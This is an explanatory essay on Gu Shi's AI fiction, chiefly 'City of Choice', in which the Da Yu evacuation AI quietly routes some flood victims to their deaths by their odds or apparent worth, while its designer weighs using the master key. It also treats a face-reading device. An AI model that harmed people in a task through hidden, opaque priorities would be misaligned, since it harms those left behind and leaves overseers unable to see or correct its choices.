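# Gu Shi's fiction about artificial intelligence in planned cities

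## Who is Gu Shi, and how does planning work shape the cities in the fiction?

Gu Shi (顾适, born 1985) is a Chinese science fiction writer and an urban planner at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design. Several of her stories concern artificial intelligence in cities. The central one is the novelette "City of Choice" (2023), in which an AI called the Da Yu system chooses the routes that residents of flood-prone Ze City take to escape rising water. It also decides, unseen, whom to leave behind. The protagonist, Tushan Jiao, is an urban planner who helped design the system.

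Gu Shi took a bachelor's degree in urban planning at Tongji University in Shanghai and a master's at the China Academy, where she has been a researcher since 2012. She published her first stories in 2011. By the spring of 2020, according to Tongji University's *Tongji alumna GU Shi launches the first science fiction short-story collection* (2020), she had published more than twenty, on subjects including AI, human hibernation and gene editing. That first collection was *Möbius Continuum*, and a second, *2181 Overture*, followed. Her prizes include two Galaxy Awards, the most prestigious prize in Chinese science fiction, and three Xingyun ("Nebula") Awards, according to the University of Leeds' book-club page *August 2023* (2023). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gu Shi* places her in a Chinese tradition of science fiction that teaches, but describes her as unusually sensitive to how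 scientific progress affects people's emotions and ethics.

Planners work out what a city should build, where, and in what order, and what rules the builders must follow. Zheng (2023), in *城市规划和当代科学技术* ("Urban planning and contemporary science and technology"), describes the field as both a body of thought and a practice that runs from drawing up plans to managing the results. The discipline is only a little over a century old. Its theory covers the ethics of planning and the limits of a planner's authority. Zheng also calls infrastructure the city's lifeline, which needs systematic technology to run, maintain and renew. These ideas already outline much of "City of Choice". Planning could also be called a kind of fiction. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, describes it as speculative storytelling, in which people try out alternative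 versions of a place before they build one.

### Between the blueprint and the disaster

In a round table for Literary Hub (2025), Gu Shi said that the futures in planning forecasts are often too optimistic, "idealistic, and hopeful blueprints", whereas most science fiction starts from a crisis, such as a natural disaster or an AI catastrophe. She was looking for a middle ground with "City of Choice", and her approach was roughly to lay out a planned city and then have it flood.

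The hopeful half came from the commission. In July 2021 the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University announced a Climate Imagination Fellowship. According to ASU News' *Climate Imagination Fellows inspire visions of resilient climate futures*, its premise was that tales of megastorms and crop failures leave many people feeling helpless, and that people need pictures of success to work toward. Each fellow was to write one short story and a set of very brief ones, starting from local conditions and consulting experts. The first four fellows included one Chinese writer, Xia Jia, but not Gu Shi, and Locus' *2021 Climate Imagination Fellows* (2021) lists the same four names. Gu Shi joined later, and Sixth Tone's *Why Climate Change Is Missing From China's Sci-Fi Boom* (2023) describes "City of Choice" as work she did as a fellow.

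The magazine *Beijing Literature* published the story in July 2023 as 择城. The first character, pronounced *ze*, means "to choose", and the title sounds like the name of the city. Ken Liu, the American novelist who also translated Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, dates his English version to 26 October 2023. It appeared in *The Climate Action Almanac*, an anthology free to read online, alongside a second Gu Shi story, "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean". Arizona State University held the launch in January 2024 to invite communities to imagine good climate futures of their own, according to ASU News' *New book makes a case for climate optimism* (2024). The MIT Press published the print edition under a new title in December 2025, and the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Climate Imagination* page links to free copies of both versions.

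Readers can disagree about whether the story is hopeful. Seamus Sullivan, reviewing the print edition in Strange Horizons, called it the most pessimistic piece in the book. Ezeiyoke (2026), in *A review of Climate Imagination*, reported getting angry, then happy, then angry again, because every decision in it has a downside. Gu Shi herself describes a modest hope. She told Literary Hub that the world could well become worse than it has ever been, but that people can still deal with the problem in front of them, as far as they are able, and stay fair when the decisions are hard. She called the refusal to give up perhaps the greatest form of hope. This kind of hope doesn't depend on a good outcome, so it is compatible with a very dark plot.

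### The flood hero's wife

The crisis half draws on the tale of Yu the Great, who tamed China's great flood, one of the country's best-known myths. As The People's Government of Yuncheng City (2021) tells it, Emperor Yao first gave the task to Yu's father, Gun, who built dams and dikes. After nine years the floods were no better, and Yao's assistant Shun had Gun killed. Shun then gave the job to Yu, who travelled the whole country to survey the land and decided to dredge channels to drain the water. In UC San Diego's retelling, *How Yǔ the Great Tamed the Waters*, he later becomes the first monarch of the Xia dynasty.

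This legend would appeal to a planner because the father and son disagree about engineering, and the son wins by doing the fieldwork first. But the legend also has a harsher side. McLaren (2025), in *Creating Myth in the Regions*, studies the cult of Fangfeng, the guardian spirit of a mountain territory in Zhejiang province. According to classical records, Yu executed Fangfeng at about the time the Xia dynasty began. Villagers in the territory still try to clear their ancestral leader's name by telling the story with him as a flood hero.

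The most famous detail of Yu's legend is that he was so busy with the water that he passed his own door three times without going in, though his wife and child were inside. Gu Shi told Literary Hub that she wondered how the wife survived alone with that child through the years of flood. She named the novelette's protagonist after the wife, Tushan Jiao, and gave her a planning degree and two more children to look after, girls whom she rescues from a flooding building. The software that manages the escape from the water is called "Da Yu", or Great Yu, after the hero.

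In *Femininity and Chinese Identity*, a RADII profile, Gu Shi goes further and says that Yu's wife could plausibly have raised the next ruler in his absence only if the society was matriarchal. A legend can't confirm that guess as history, but the guess does help explain how the story came to be. Gu Shi's early protagonists were men by default, a habit she picked up from Western science fiction of the 1970s and 1980s, and readers in English asked why "Möbius Continuum" had no women in it. Other foreign readers found nothing distinctly Chinese in her early work. "City of Choice" answers both complaints. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records that Gu Shi once denied writing a particularly "female" kind of science fiction. The RADII profile nevertheless describes her storytelling as feminist, and as part of a wider effort in science fiction to show people undesirable futures so that they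 can resist them.

### A city built to flood

The novelette takes place several decades from now. Every summer brings a Flood Season, when water covers the roads, plazas, green spaces and lower floors of buildings. Because the flood comes every year, Gu Shi treats it as a condition to design for, like winter in a northern city, rather than as a matter for the emergency services, like a once-in-a-century flood. Most of what she builds in the story follows from this.

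The main invention is the integrated compound, a self-sufficient block of housing and services. Sullivan describes it most fully, as apartment blocks with their own day care, vegetable gardens, power plants and waste treatment, where people can wait for the water to go down. In an ordinary city, electricity comes from a plant many kilometres away, food arrives by truck and sewage leaves through pipes, so a flood that closes the streets or damages a substation can cut off thousands of homes that are themselves dry. The compound keeps these services within the block, but each block then needs its own plant and people to run it. Those people have children, which is presumably why the compound includes day care.

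For people who have to move, Ze City has cars with emergency flotation devices and a navigation system for flood evacuations. Elsewhere in this future, whole towns have moved from land to interlocking modular platforms at sea. "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean" shows one of these floating cities from a young girl's point of view.

Brookins, in *Jake Casella Brookins Reviews The Climate Action Almanac*, a piece for the magazine *Locus*, found some of the inventions "a bit cartoonish and neoliberal" and gave the amphibious private car as an example. "Neoliberal" here presumably means that each household has to buy its own safety. The criticism seems fair, since a floating car protects whoever owns it, and a planner might be expected to think first of buses and boats. The compounds partly answer it, because they are shared infrastructure and could hardly be anything else. The cars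 also matter to the plot, because thousands of separate vehicles need thousands of separate routes, which somebody or something has to assign. A convoy of buses would leave the Da Yu system much less to decide. Brookins thought the ethical questions around the evacuation software were far better than the gadgets, and he preferred the story to "Mothership", which he found slightly rose-tinted.

### Repair the city or replace it

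Tushan Jiao plans the construction of integrated compounds, and her work puts her in conflict with a younger rival, Dan Zhu. Tushan Jiao believes in incremental progress, while Dan Zhu wants a whole new model of urban development. The Sixth Tone essay treats their quarrel as the more original of the novelette's two central dilemmas. The other is whether an AI should have any part in governing. The essay connects the quarrel to the idea of a "soft apocalypse", in which climate change brings sudden disasters, such as floods or heat waves, and people slowly lose the will to fight during the long stretches between them. Leaders make small adjustments and hope these will be enough, because they might lose power in a real upheaval, while the young have more to lose and no power to change anything.

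A planner could defend either adapting the old city or replacing it. The floods will return next summer, and a compound finished this year shelters people this year. Nobody can empty a city of millions while a better kind of city is still being designed. But each improvement makes it a little easier to stay in a place that floods, and adds another expensive building that a later generation must protect or abandon. Many small, sensible improvements can together commit a city to the wrong site for a century. Among Gu Shi's inventions, the compound and the floating car keep the old city going, while the platforms at sea replace it.

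Sixth Tone sides with Dan Zhu, whose boldness it takes as an argument for speculative fiction as a cure for complacency. Gu Shi might not agree. She advised in Literary Hub that people act within their abilities on the problem of the present moment, which is close to Tushan Jiao's position. A complete new model for the city is also the sort of rosy blueprint that she says her own profession produces too easily. Still, she gives Dan Zhu a reasonable case for radical change, and Tushan Jiao, the gradualist, helped design the Da Yu system and must decide at the end whether to shut it down.

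### What Gu Shi has said about AI

Gu Shi has said little on record in English about AI itself. She mentions it twice in passing in the Literary Hub round table. She says that AI catastrophes, like natural disasters, are a standard starting point for science fiction, and her summary of "City of Choice" describes Tushan Jiao repeatedly escaping with her three children "aided by artificial intelligence". That is a strikingly mild description of the Da Yu system, though it is accurate as far as it goes, since the family does get away. Gu doesn't say in either remark whether a real city should use such a system, and Tushan Jiao's doubts can't be assumed to be Gu's own position on policy.

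Gu Shi has said more about fiction as a warning. In the RADII profile, she gives the example of *The Handmaid's Tale*, Margaret Atwood's novel about a state that strips women of their rights. She argues that since the book came out, people recognise the signs as soon as real events begin to resemble it, and know they must not let the resemblance go further. She also quotes the critic San Feng, who told her that the world did not become cyberpunk precisely because somebody wrote cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about high technology and social decay, usually under corporate rule. On this view, a story is an easy way to try out a future, and readers who dislike what they see can resist it in time.

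San Feng's line is hard to test because we have no world without cyberpunk to compare with ours, and many people would say ours became fairly cyberpunk anyway. The claim about *The Handmaid's Tale* is weaker and easier to accept. A well-known story gives people a shared name for a danger, so they can point it out quickly, whether or not they manage to stop it. "City of Choice" may have had more room to do this in China than elsewhere. According to Sixth Tone, Chinese science fiction writers had paid little attention to global warming and were more drawn to the utopian promise of AI and the life sciences.

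## How does the evacuation AI in "City of Choice" work, and whom does it leave behind?

According to Sixth Tone, the Da Yu system is meant to make residents' escape more efficient overall, so as to "reduce casualties and economic losses" from climate disasters. Few city governments would object to that purpose, but it contains at least two quantities, deaths and money, and a computer comparing thousands of possible evacuation plans needs a single score to rank them by. Suppose three people would die under one plan, while under another two people would die and a power station would be lost. Somebody has to decide how much damage outweighs a death, or the system has to learn an exchange rate between the two during training. Either way, the rate becomes part of the system's objective, the quantity it works to maximise.

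"Overall" casualties could also fall every year even if the same district drowned each time, and the evacuations would still count as improving by that measure.

### From data to directions

The system runs on big data, according to Sixth Tone, and Brookins adds that it picks who lives and who dies from people's statistical profiles. A statistical profile predicts something about one person from records of other people who resemble her. A computer can calculate how often seventy-year-old women in similar buildings have got down from the fourth floor in time, but not whether a particular woman will. Her location, her walking speed and the depth of the water outside all affect whether she can escape, while her income and occupation mainly indicate what the city would lose without her. The designers can therefore limit what the system can favour by limiting the records they give it, but only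 partly, since a home address reveals a lot about income.

In *Imagining a Writer's Toolkit for Hopeful Climate Futures*, Eschrich and Finn, who edited the print anthology, call the AI's "acculturation and training" a key plot arc, including how it learns to value certain people and factors more than others. "Acculturation" usually describes a newcomer absorbing a society's values, which is a fair description of what can happen in real machine learning. Engineers usually run the system on many past or simulated floods, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring choices become more likely, rather than writing a rule for every case.

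Preferences can enter through the score, for example if the designers count an engineer's death as a bigger loss than a cleaner's. They can also enter through the records. If rescuers in earlier floods went to the rich districts first, more people survived there. A system trained on records of those floods will then predict that rescues in rich districts are more likely to succeed, even if nobody programmed it to prefer the rich.

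Residents get their routes from what Brookins calls an app. A flooded city has few dry roads, and each holds only so many cars, so sending one family down the fast road uses up space that another family needed. Directions feel like advice, and nobody expects a navigation app to ration road space. A driver can't see who got a better route than hers, so if the water catches her, she can't tell whether the app gave her a bad route or the flood was too severe. An app like this could leave people behind without refusing anyone help, by giving them a slower road or a later departure.

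Eschrich and Finn mention that the servers stay in a building that a flood could easily destroy. If the water reached them during an evacuation, every car that depended on the system could lose its directions at once.

Sixth Tone describes the algorithm as a black box, a system whose outputs people can see without knowing the reasons for them. This applies even to Tushan Jiao, who helped design it. A designer can know the objective and the training data and still be unable to say why one family got the slow road, because the answer lies in the combined effect of a huge number of values set during training. She can still test the algorithm from outside by running the same flood again with one detail changed, such as the family's income, and checking whether the route changes.

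### The test flood

At the start of the story, Tushan Jiao rescues the two girls during a test of the Da Yu system, according to Eschrich and Finn, so the system is being tested on real residents in a real flood. The girls' parents die in the flood, and Tushan Jiao adopts the girls and raises them with her own daughter. In Literary Hub's *On the Urgency of Climate Change* (2025), Gu Shi adds that one of the girls later dies of illness and the other becomes a politician.

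Tushan Jiao has been raising the girls, and she later realises that her own software left their parents and the rest of their family to die. According to the Strange Horizons review, the system did this because it calculated that their odds of survival were lower.

On this account, nothing malfunctioned. A team checking the trial would probably compare the number of people who got out with the forecast. The forecast would already include the deaths of a family with poor odds, so the total would not lead anyone to examine them. Tushan Jiao has reason to do so because she lives with the survivors.

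The rescue also shows that people's odds of survival depend partly on how much help they get, since the girls lived because a person came for them. The Da Yu system decides some of that help itself. If it sent none to people with poor odds, most of them would die, and engineers would use the records of those deaths to train the next version, which would then have firmer evidence that such people can't be saved. Any predictor that learns from the results of its own decisions can fall into this loop, and in a city that floods every summer, the loop could repeat every year.

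### Odds of survival or value to the city

Readers of the novelette disagree about the rule the system follows. Strange Horizons describes it as abandoning people who are unlikely to survive. Sixth Tone says it appears to screen for "high-value individuals" and prioritise their escape. Brookins describes it as making "long-term utilitarian decisions". Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice produces the greatest total wellbeing. "Long-term" suggests that the system considers more than who survives the flood, perhaps including how many years the survivors have left or what they will go on to do for other people.

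These descriptions are compatible if the system uses both odds and value. It could multiply each person's chance of survival by a weight for how much that person matters. The girls' family might then have lost out because of poor odds, and another family because of a low weight. The editors' remark about valuing "certain people and factors" suggests a mixed rule, and Eschrich had been working with Gu Shi since 2021. The system's stated purpose also suggests one, since a system that must limit economic losses can easily end up rating people by what they earn.

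The novelette's own wording offers a hint, too. In a passage that Ezeiyoke quotes, a character imagines that going forward will take the lives of the powerless, and asks, "is it right to sacrifice them in the name of some greater 'good'?" The word "powerless" more naturally describes a person's place in society, which would matter most to a system that ranks people by worth, though it could also describe someone old or ill, whose odds would be poor as well. The likeliest reading, then, is that the Da Yu system judges people's worth as well as counting them. None of these accounts gives a formula, and a black-box system may not have a simple one.

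Sixth Tone was right to write "appears", though, because if nobody can see the system's reasons, the evidence for a preference is the pattern of who escapes, which can mislead. Households with one of Ze City's floating cars have better odds, so a system that only maximised the number of survivors might still favour them, and an onlooker would see the well-off leaving first. To find out whether wealth itself counts, somebody would have to compare people with different jobs but equal odds. If the surgeon still leaves before a cleaner with the same odds, the system is putting a value on the people themselves.

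### One road, two hundred people

A small example, which isn't from the story, illustrates the difference between the rules. One route out of a flooding district has room for 100 people, but two groups of 100 need it. Each person in Group A has a 90% chance of survival if the system gives them the route and a 40% chance if it doesn't. For each person in Group B, the chances are 50% and 10%.

Under a rule that maximizes the number of survivors, A gets the route, because 100 people can then be expected to survive, 90 in A and 10 in B. The expected total is 90 if B gets it, with 50 survivors in B and 40 in A.

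If the system instead counts each life in B as 1.5, perhaps because B has many people rated as valuable, giving the route to A scores 90 plus 15, or 105, and giving it to B scores 40 plus 75, or 115. The rule then picks B, and ten more people die than under the first rule. Any weight above 1.25 would change the decision, because giving the route to B instead of A loses 50 lives in A and gains 40 in B.

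A third possibility is to toss a coin between the groups. On average this saves 95 people.

| Rule | Who gets the route | Expected survivors | Chance for a person in A | Chance for a person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every life equally | A | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Count each life in B as 1.5 | B | 90 | 40% | 50% |
| Toss a coin | A or B | 95 | 65% | 30% |

Counting lives also differs from ranking people by their odds, although both favour A in this example. Suppose the people in A had an 80% chance even without the road, because they live on high ground. If A were sent, 100 people would still survive, but if B were sent, 130 would, since 80 people in A would get out by themselves. A system that ranked people by their odds would still give the road to A, who hardly needed it, while one that counted lives properly would compare how many more people the road would save in each group.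 The one-line explanation in Strange Horizons, that the family had lower odds, would fit either system.

### Two different complaints

With the original numbers, a woman in group B has a 10% chance of survival under the rule that counts every life equally, when she could have had 50%, because people like her are hard to save. The system's defenders can reasonably answer that her life counted exactly as much as anyone else's and that the rule saved the most people. They could add that if none of the 200 had known which group they were in, each would have had a 50% chance under this rule, against 47.5% with the coin and 45% with the weights, so everyone would have had a reason to agree to it in advance.

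That answer works better for a single flood than for Ze City. The water comes back every summer, and someone who walks slowly this year will probably walk slowly next year and go to the back of the queue again. She can reasonably say that she always knew which group she was in and never agreed to anything. The coin would raise her chance from 10% to 30%, but five more people would die on average. Many people would reject that trade, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. Sixth Tone sees the system as embodying science fiction's classic paradox between efficiency and equality, which arises here even though nobody has rated any life below another. Gu Shi calls for fairness in hard decisions, but that doesn't settle which of these rules would be fair.

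A man in group A has a different complaint under the weighted rule. His chance fell from 90% to 40% because the system counted his life as two thirds of someone else's. The rule also saved fewer people, so its defender has to argue that the people in B were worth more. How bad that sounds depends on where the weight of 1.5 came from.

Perhaps group B consists of doctors and the engineers who run the power plants in the integrated compounds, and each of them will save others after the flood. The extra half then stands for half a life saved later. On that view everybody still counts equally, and the weight is a factual claim that someone could check. Brookins's "long-term" decisions may be of this kind. But perhaps the people in B simply earn more and their deaths would show up as a larger economic loss, in which case the man in A died because he was poor. A black box could apply the same weight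 in both cases, and the people it left behind would have no way to learn which reason applied to them.

The Strange Horizons review compares Gu Shi's novelette with Vandana Singh's "Three-World Cantata", from the same anthology. In one of Singh's futures, guns and sensors cordon off the parts of the world that seem worth saving, and the rest is regretfully sacrificed. Eschrich and Finn describe the response to climate change in that future as fixated on two numbers, global temperature and atmospheric carbon dioxide. The Da Yu system runs a similar risk within one city, since a total can improve while the people ranked lowest get nothing.

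The example assumes there is only one road, which an urban planner would probably notice first. With a second road of the same size, both groups could leave, and 140 people would be expected to survive, 40 more than under the best of the three rules. The Strange Horizons review credits Gu Shi with treating human sacrifice as a choice and not a grim necessity. Whoever decided how many roads to build, years before the flood, made part of that choice.

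## Who can switch the system off, and should they?

Tushan Jiao can switch off the Da Yu system because she holds its master key. Eschrich and Finn explain that she inherits the key from her partner and boss when he retires. In a real city, this much control would probably belong to a public office whose holder answered to somebody, rather than pass from one colleague to another.

The key presumably lets her turn the whole system off, since that is the decision she faces at the end. A master key normally opens every door, so it may also let her change how the system works. A person who can only switch it on or off has to either accept all its faults or lose it.

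A flood could also switch the system off by destroying the building that houses its servers. If the chance of that were 2% each summer, the chance of it happening at least once in thirty years would be about 45%. Tushan Jiao therefore can't guarantee that the system stays on. Whatever she decides, the city needs a second way to evacuate people, and it should move the servers uphill.

Eschrich and Finn mention the servers while describing how strangely reluctant she is to leave Ze City, even as the floods become more frequent. She gave birth to one daughter there, found two more and helped to create the AI. Leaving the servers in a risky building may be a sign of the same attachment.

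### The daughter's problem

In Literary Hub's *On the Urgency of Climate Change, Creating Hope in a Crisis* (2025), Gu Shi says the adopted daughter who became a politician "passes on a difficult problem" to her mother at the end of the story. Gu doesn't name the problem, but it is almost certainly the shutdown, which Sixth Tone describes as Tushan Jiao's final decision.

Neither woman is neutral about the system. It left the daughter's birth parents to die. The mother was one of its designers, and it has helped her family escape several floods. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the daughter knows why her birth parents died, but if she does, her request is close to an accusation.

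Vandana Singh, another writer in the anthology, complains in the same Literary Hub conversation that earlier generations of privileged people are handing the young a planet on its way to catastrophe. Unusually, Gu Shi's ending has the younger woman hand the problem back to the older generation. She is a politician and may be avoiding a decision that would ruin her, or she may be making a fair demand that the system's makers deal with what they made.

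As Sixth Tone describes the ending, Tushan Jiao must decide whether to shut the system down. She knows that doing so will kill millions of people, and she hesitates. Neither the critics nor Gu Shi report what she does next. Brookins mentions the story's "eventual skepticism towards life-altering AI policies", which suggests that the story is critical of the system by the end, but he also praises Gu for leaving the central ethical questions open. Both can be true, since Tushan Jiao could stop trusting the system and still be unable to turn it off.

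### Where the millions come from

The case for leaving the system on depends mostly on that number. If the system wrongly abandoned 2,000 people every summer, those deaths would take 500 years to reach one million, so anyone who counts only deaths would keep it running.

A shutdown might not help even the people the system treats worst. Without assigned routes, everybody would head for the same few dry roads, and the households with floating cars would do best. People who are slow, ill or poor could easily have a worse chance in that traffic jam than they have now under the Da Yu system. Sixth Tone describes a conflict between efficiency and equality, which fits the system's rule better than it fits the decision to switch the system off, because a shutdown gives up efficiency without necessarily gaining any equality.

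But the number of people who would die in a shutdown depends on how else the city could evacuate them. Suppose Ze City has ten million residents. In the system's early years, it gets 99% of them out of a severe flood, and wardens with sirens and printed maps could still get out 97%. Switching it off would then lead to 200,000 more deaths. Thirty years later, the wardens have retired, few residents have ever had to choose a route for themselves, and the old methods would save only 70%. Switching it off would now lead to 2.9 million more deaths, although the system is no better than it was. In this example, most of those deaths would result from the city having neglected its alternatives.

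The time of year also matters. If Tushan Jiao switched the system off in autumn, the city would have most of a year to train wardens, mark routes and hold drills. The figure of "millions" presumably holds only if nobody uses that time, or if the water is already rising when she has to choose.

### The case for shutdown

The arguments for switching the system off can't rely on this summer's death toll. One is that if the city can't manage without the system now, stopping will probably be even harder in ten years, and by then the people with the worst routes will have been through ten more floods. This is a good reason to start preparing for a shutdown, but a weaker reason to switch the system off tonight.

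A stronger argument is that residents haven't consented to the risk. They follow the app because they believe it is meant to save them, and Brookins says that its long-term decisions about who lives and who dies come to light only during the story. People can reasonably accept a serious risk if they know about it. A woman who knew that the system would probably leave her behind could set off a day early, move to another district or make an arrangement with a neighbour who has a boat. Because she doesn't know, she loses a chance to protect herself that she needs more than most people do.

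Sending help away from someone is also different from failing to save her, and many people feel that difference strongly. A defender of the system could answer that the difference means nothing to the person who drowns. But everyone else in the city lives under the same rule, even in years without floods, and has reason to wonder where they rank.

However, shutting the system down also raises a moral problem. Ezeiyoke quotes a passage about sacrificing the powerless for a greater "good", which begins with a character asking, "Should I really go forward?" Ezeiyoke doesn't identify the speaker or explain what going forward would involve. The obvious reading is that the Da Yu system makes the sacrifice. If the speaker is instead Tushan Jiao, holding the key, the powerless are the people who would die in the shutdown, and the greater good is a city where a machine no longer chooses among residents.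 Ezeiyoke includes "the decision to freedom" among the choices that involve a loss, which fits the second reading at least as well.

### Can officials hand over the blame?

An essay in Sixth Tone asks whether decision-makers can escape their ethical responsibility by passing choices to an AI. It clearly implies that they can't, and that seems right, although there are good reasons to delegate that have nothing to do with avoiding blame. A mayor deciding at three in the morning which district gets the last dry road would be tired and frightened, and people with her private number would have an advantage. A rule that officials set before anybody knows which streets will flood is likely to be fairer. The officials still make the decision, but they make it earlier and only once instead of thousands of times.

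This defence works only if the officials know what the rule is. When they delegate to a human deputy, they can ask for her reasons, she can refuse an order she finds monstrous, and a court can punish her if she behaves badly. The Da Yu system can't share their responsibility in any of these ways. Because it is a black box, the officials can't say exactly what they have agreed to, but they are still responsible for agreeing to it.

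Until Tushan Jiao works out what happened to the girls' family, her ignorance partly excuses her, and her worst fault is probably that she didn't check. Once she knows, leaving the system on is her own decision, and she makes it again every summer. Hesitating also has consequences, because if a flood arrives while she is still thinking, the system will run as before.

Brookins is most impressed by the question of who should make these decisions. The plot gives the job to one planner, which is hard to defend because nobody chose her and she would be judging her own work. Voters would have a better claim, and a referendum would at least let the city choose its rule in public. But if the system gives most residents a better chance of escaping, they could vote by a huge majority to keep it, and the people it leaves behind would lose again. Those people would need protection that a majority couldn't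 vote away, such as a guaranteed minimum of help for everyone.

Libia Brenda, who also wrote for the anthology, told Literary Hub that imagining a better future means setting aside the lone hero and drawing on the strengths of a community. One woman with a master key is that kind of hero, and the position seems to bring her mainly distress.

### Other options

The critics describe only two choices for Tushan Jiao, leaving the system on or shutting it down, and a planner would probably ask why there are no others. Neither the critics nor Gu Shi, in her remarks about the story, mentions any attempt to change the system's objective, publish that objective or let residents appeal. All three could work to some extent.

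Changing the objective need not cause many more deaths. In the earlier example of the single road, reserving a fifth of the places for the group with poor odds would raise their chance of survival from 10% to 18% and reduce the expected number of survivors among the 200 people by two. It would be harder to make sure the system had learned the new rule. Its makers could run simulated floods, but they would only find out how it behaved in a real flood when one happened, and the girls' family was left to die in their previous test on real residents.

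The city couldn't publish a simple formula if the system doesn't contain one, but it could publish who escaped and who didn't, by age, district and income. Some households would then try to manipulate their records to get a better route, and the rich would probably be best at it, but people with a poor chance of escaping would finally know that.

Appeals are useless while the water is rising, so they would have to happen in the dry months. Each winter the city could tell every household which road and departure time it would get in a typical flood. Anyone given a bad road or time could ask for a rescue boat or a home in an integrated compound. This would also help with the problem that the system predicts some people's deaths partly because nobody helped people like them before.

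These remedies would take money, staff and several dry seasons, and they would do little to help anyone during a flood. They would also be much less dramatic as a final scene than a woman holding a key.

### An obedient system

In the critics' published accounts, the Da Yu system does what it learned to do in training, and at least one of the people who built it didn't understand what that was. None of these accounts describes it resisting the master key, deceiving its designers or pursuing a plan of its own.

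The system can serve its stated purpose by leaving behind a family with poor odds. A designer might object that this disobeys the spirit of the instructions, because the team surely never meant it to abandon families, but the fault lies in what the designers asked for or failed to rule out.

Tushan Jiao can still technically switch the system off, but she has lost most of her practical freedom to do so because the city has come to depend on the system. An inspector visiting Ze City could easily miss this loss of control, because they would find a working off switch and a named person in charge of it. To learn whether the switch was still a real safeguard, the inspector would have to ask how many people would die if somebody used it. The city could keep that number down by switching the system off for a practice evacuation every winter.

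### Pessimism and fairness

Chinese criticism of 择城 is scarce. The main exception is the Sixth Tone essay, which David Ball translated into English. Gu Shi told Literary Hub that, in her experience, Chinese scholars of climate fiction mostly study foreign works and there are too few Chinese works to make a trend, which may help explain the scarcity. She began joining discussions of the genre in China only after finishing her two stories for the anthology.

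The English-language reviewer for Strange Horizons finds Gu's work pessimistic, largely because of what Tushan Jiao learns about the girls' family. Gu insists that people can choose whether to sacrifice others, but even this feels to the reviewer like "a last, desperate attempt to maintain some relationship with morality", since nothing guarantees that they will choose rightly.

Gu Shi told Literary Hub that she hadn't realised before she started how hard it would be to write hopeful climate fiction. In the same conversation, Singh describes hope as a deliberate and defiant stance, based on the thought that giving up can only make things worse. This is close to Gu's refusal to give up. The reviewer judges how bad Tushan Jiao's situation is, while Gu describes how a person should behave in it.

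Gu also asks for fairness in hard decisions, which is more demanding than persistence. Her advice to solve the problem of the present moment seems to favour leaving the system on during a flood, because people on the road need directions. But a fair person who knew what the system was doing would also have to spend the dry months changing it or building a replacement. Gu hasn't said that Tushan Jiao should do this, but this course best fits both parts of her advice.

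Her remarks about families further complicate fairness. She told Literary Hub that when disasters break down wider social ties, families become people's last strongholds, and that generations make different choices because their positions and responsibilities differ. In the novelette, Tushan Jiao makes a new family out of two girls who lost theirs, probably the kindest act in the story. But family loyalty is not a fair rule for a city either. A mother who puts her own children in the car first is also deciding that some lives matter more to her than others, and few people would want her to run a city's evacuation that way.

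## How do algorithms enter daily life in Gu Shi's other stories?

A resident of Ze City who ignores the Da Yu system's directions may drown, so following them is hardly a free choice. In two of Gu Shi's other stories, people start using AI because it is useful or better than they are, but they don't need it to survive. "The MagiMirror Algorithm" is about a device that reads faces, and "No One at the Wild Dock" follows an AI from its first lessons to sentience. "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean", the companion piece to "City of Choice", seems to have very little to do with AI.

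### A device for reading faces

"The MagiMirror Algorithm" first appeared in Chinese in 2022. Florence Taylor's English translation followed in 2023 in *The Book of Beijing*, an anthology from the Manchester publisher Comma Press. The anthology's ten authors all live in Beijing or have a lasting connection to the city, according to China Books Review's *Beijing in Short Fiction* (2024).

The device in the story uses augmented reality, which lays computer-generated information over what a person sees. Manchester City of Literature, which advertised a talk by Gu Shi about the story, describes the device as a way to interpret the expressions of friends, lovers and colleagues. *The Book of Beijing*, a review for the University of Leeds (McGeary, 2023), quotes a passage in which the device detects ordinary emotions such as happiness and anger, as well as indifference, doubt, recollection, concealment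 and denial.

Real software of this kind usually compares a face with thousands of example faces that people have labelled, and picks the most likely label. This can work fairly well for joy, because most people agree on what a delighted face looks like. Concealment is much harder to detect, because it depends on what someone knows and isn't saying, which can differ between two people with the same expression. If the device displays both labels in the same way, its guess that a friend is hiding something will look as reliable as its label for joy.

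The main character trusts it anyway. McGeary writes that she "subsumes her own judgment" to the technology. She may do this because the people whose feelings matter most to her, her friends, lovers and colleagues, also have the most reason to hide some of those feelings.

The device could do a lot of damage even if it were quite accurate. Suppose a man hides something from his girlfriend in 50 out of 1,000 conversations. Her device detects this 90% of the time, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the honest conversations. It will give her 45 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings will be false. She can't easily find out which ones, because if she asks him about a false one, he will deny it, and the device also detects denial.

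Without the device, she would still misread him sometimes. But she would know she was guessing, and she might ask him what was wrong before deciding he was lying.

According to McGeary, the narrator has discovered by the end of the story that unlimited information isn't enough to understand people's inner lives. Even a device that never made a mistake could label a colleague's face with "sadness" without showing whether she was sad about her mother, her salary or something the narrator said yesterday. To tell, the narrator would have to know her colleague fairly well, which would be possible only by spending time with her and listening.

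### Taking the device off

The narrator can presumably stop using the device whenever she likes, but the people she looks at have no such choice and may not even know that she is using it. In a couple or an office, the device gives its user a large advantage, and the obvious defence is to get one too. Once most people in an office have one, somebody who refuses will be easy to read and unable to read anyone else, so she will be under pressure to buy one even if nobody forces her to.

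McGeary is reminded of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's remark that people now give their data to technology companies as heedlessly as aboriginal peoples gave land to European settlers in exchange for trinkets. McGeary's comparison fits only in part, because a person using a face reader gets the benefit but gives away data about someone else's face.

The algorithm's makers also have control, because they choose the labels and the example faces. If their examples of "indifference" came mostly from expressive people, the device could label shy people in Beijing indifferent. Users would have trouble noticing the error, and the more they relied on the device, the less they would practice reading faces themselves.

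### Why Beijing?

In the story, Beijing is mainly a place where people find one another hard to know. Comma Press describes the city of the anthology as one that turns close friends into strangers, and includes "future users of facial expression reading tech" among the characters the city keeps surprising. Someone who has moved to a city of more than twenty million people for work has to judge colleagues and possible partners much faster than a person in a small town, who can learn to read her neighbours over twenty years. The newcomer would be a likely buyer of a device that claimed to do this for her.

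Gu Shi's planning work is much less visible here than in "City of Choice". The reviews mention no new kind of building, road or public service, and people use the technology in their private lives. A face reader would work the same way in Shanghai or London.

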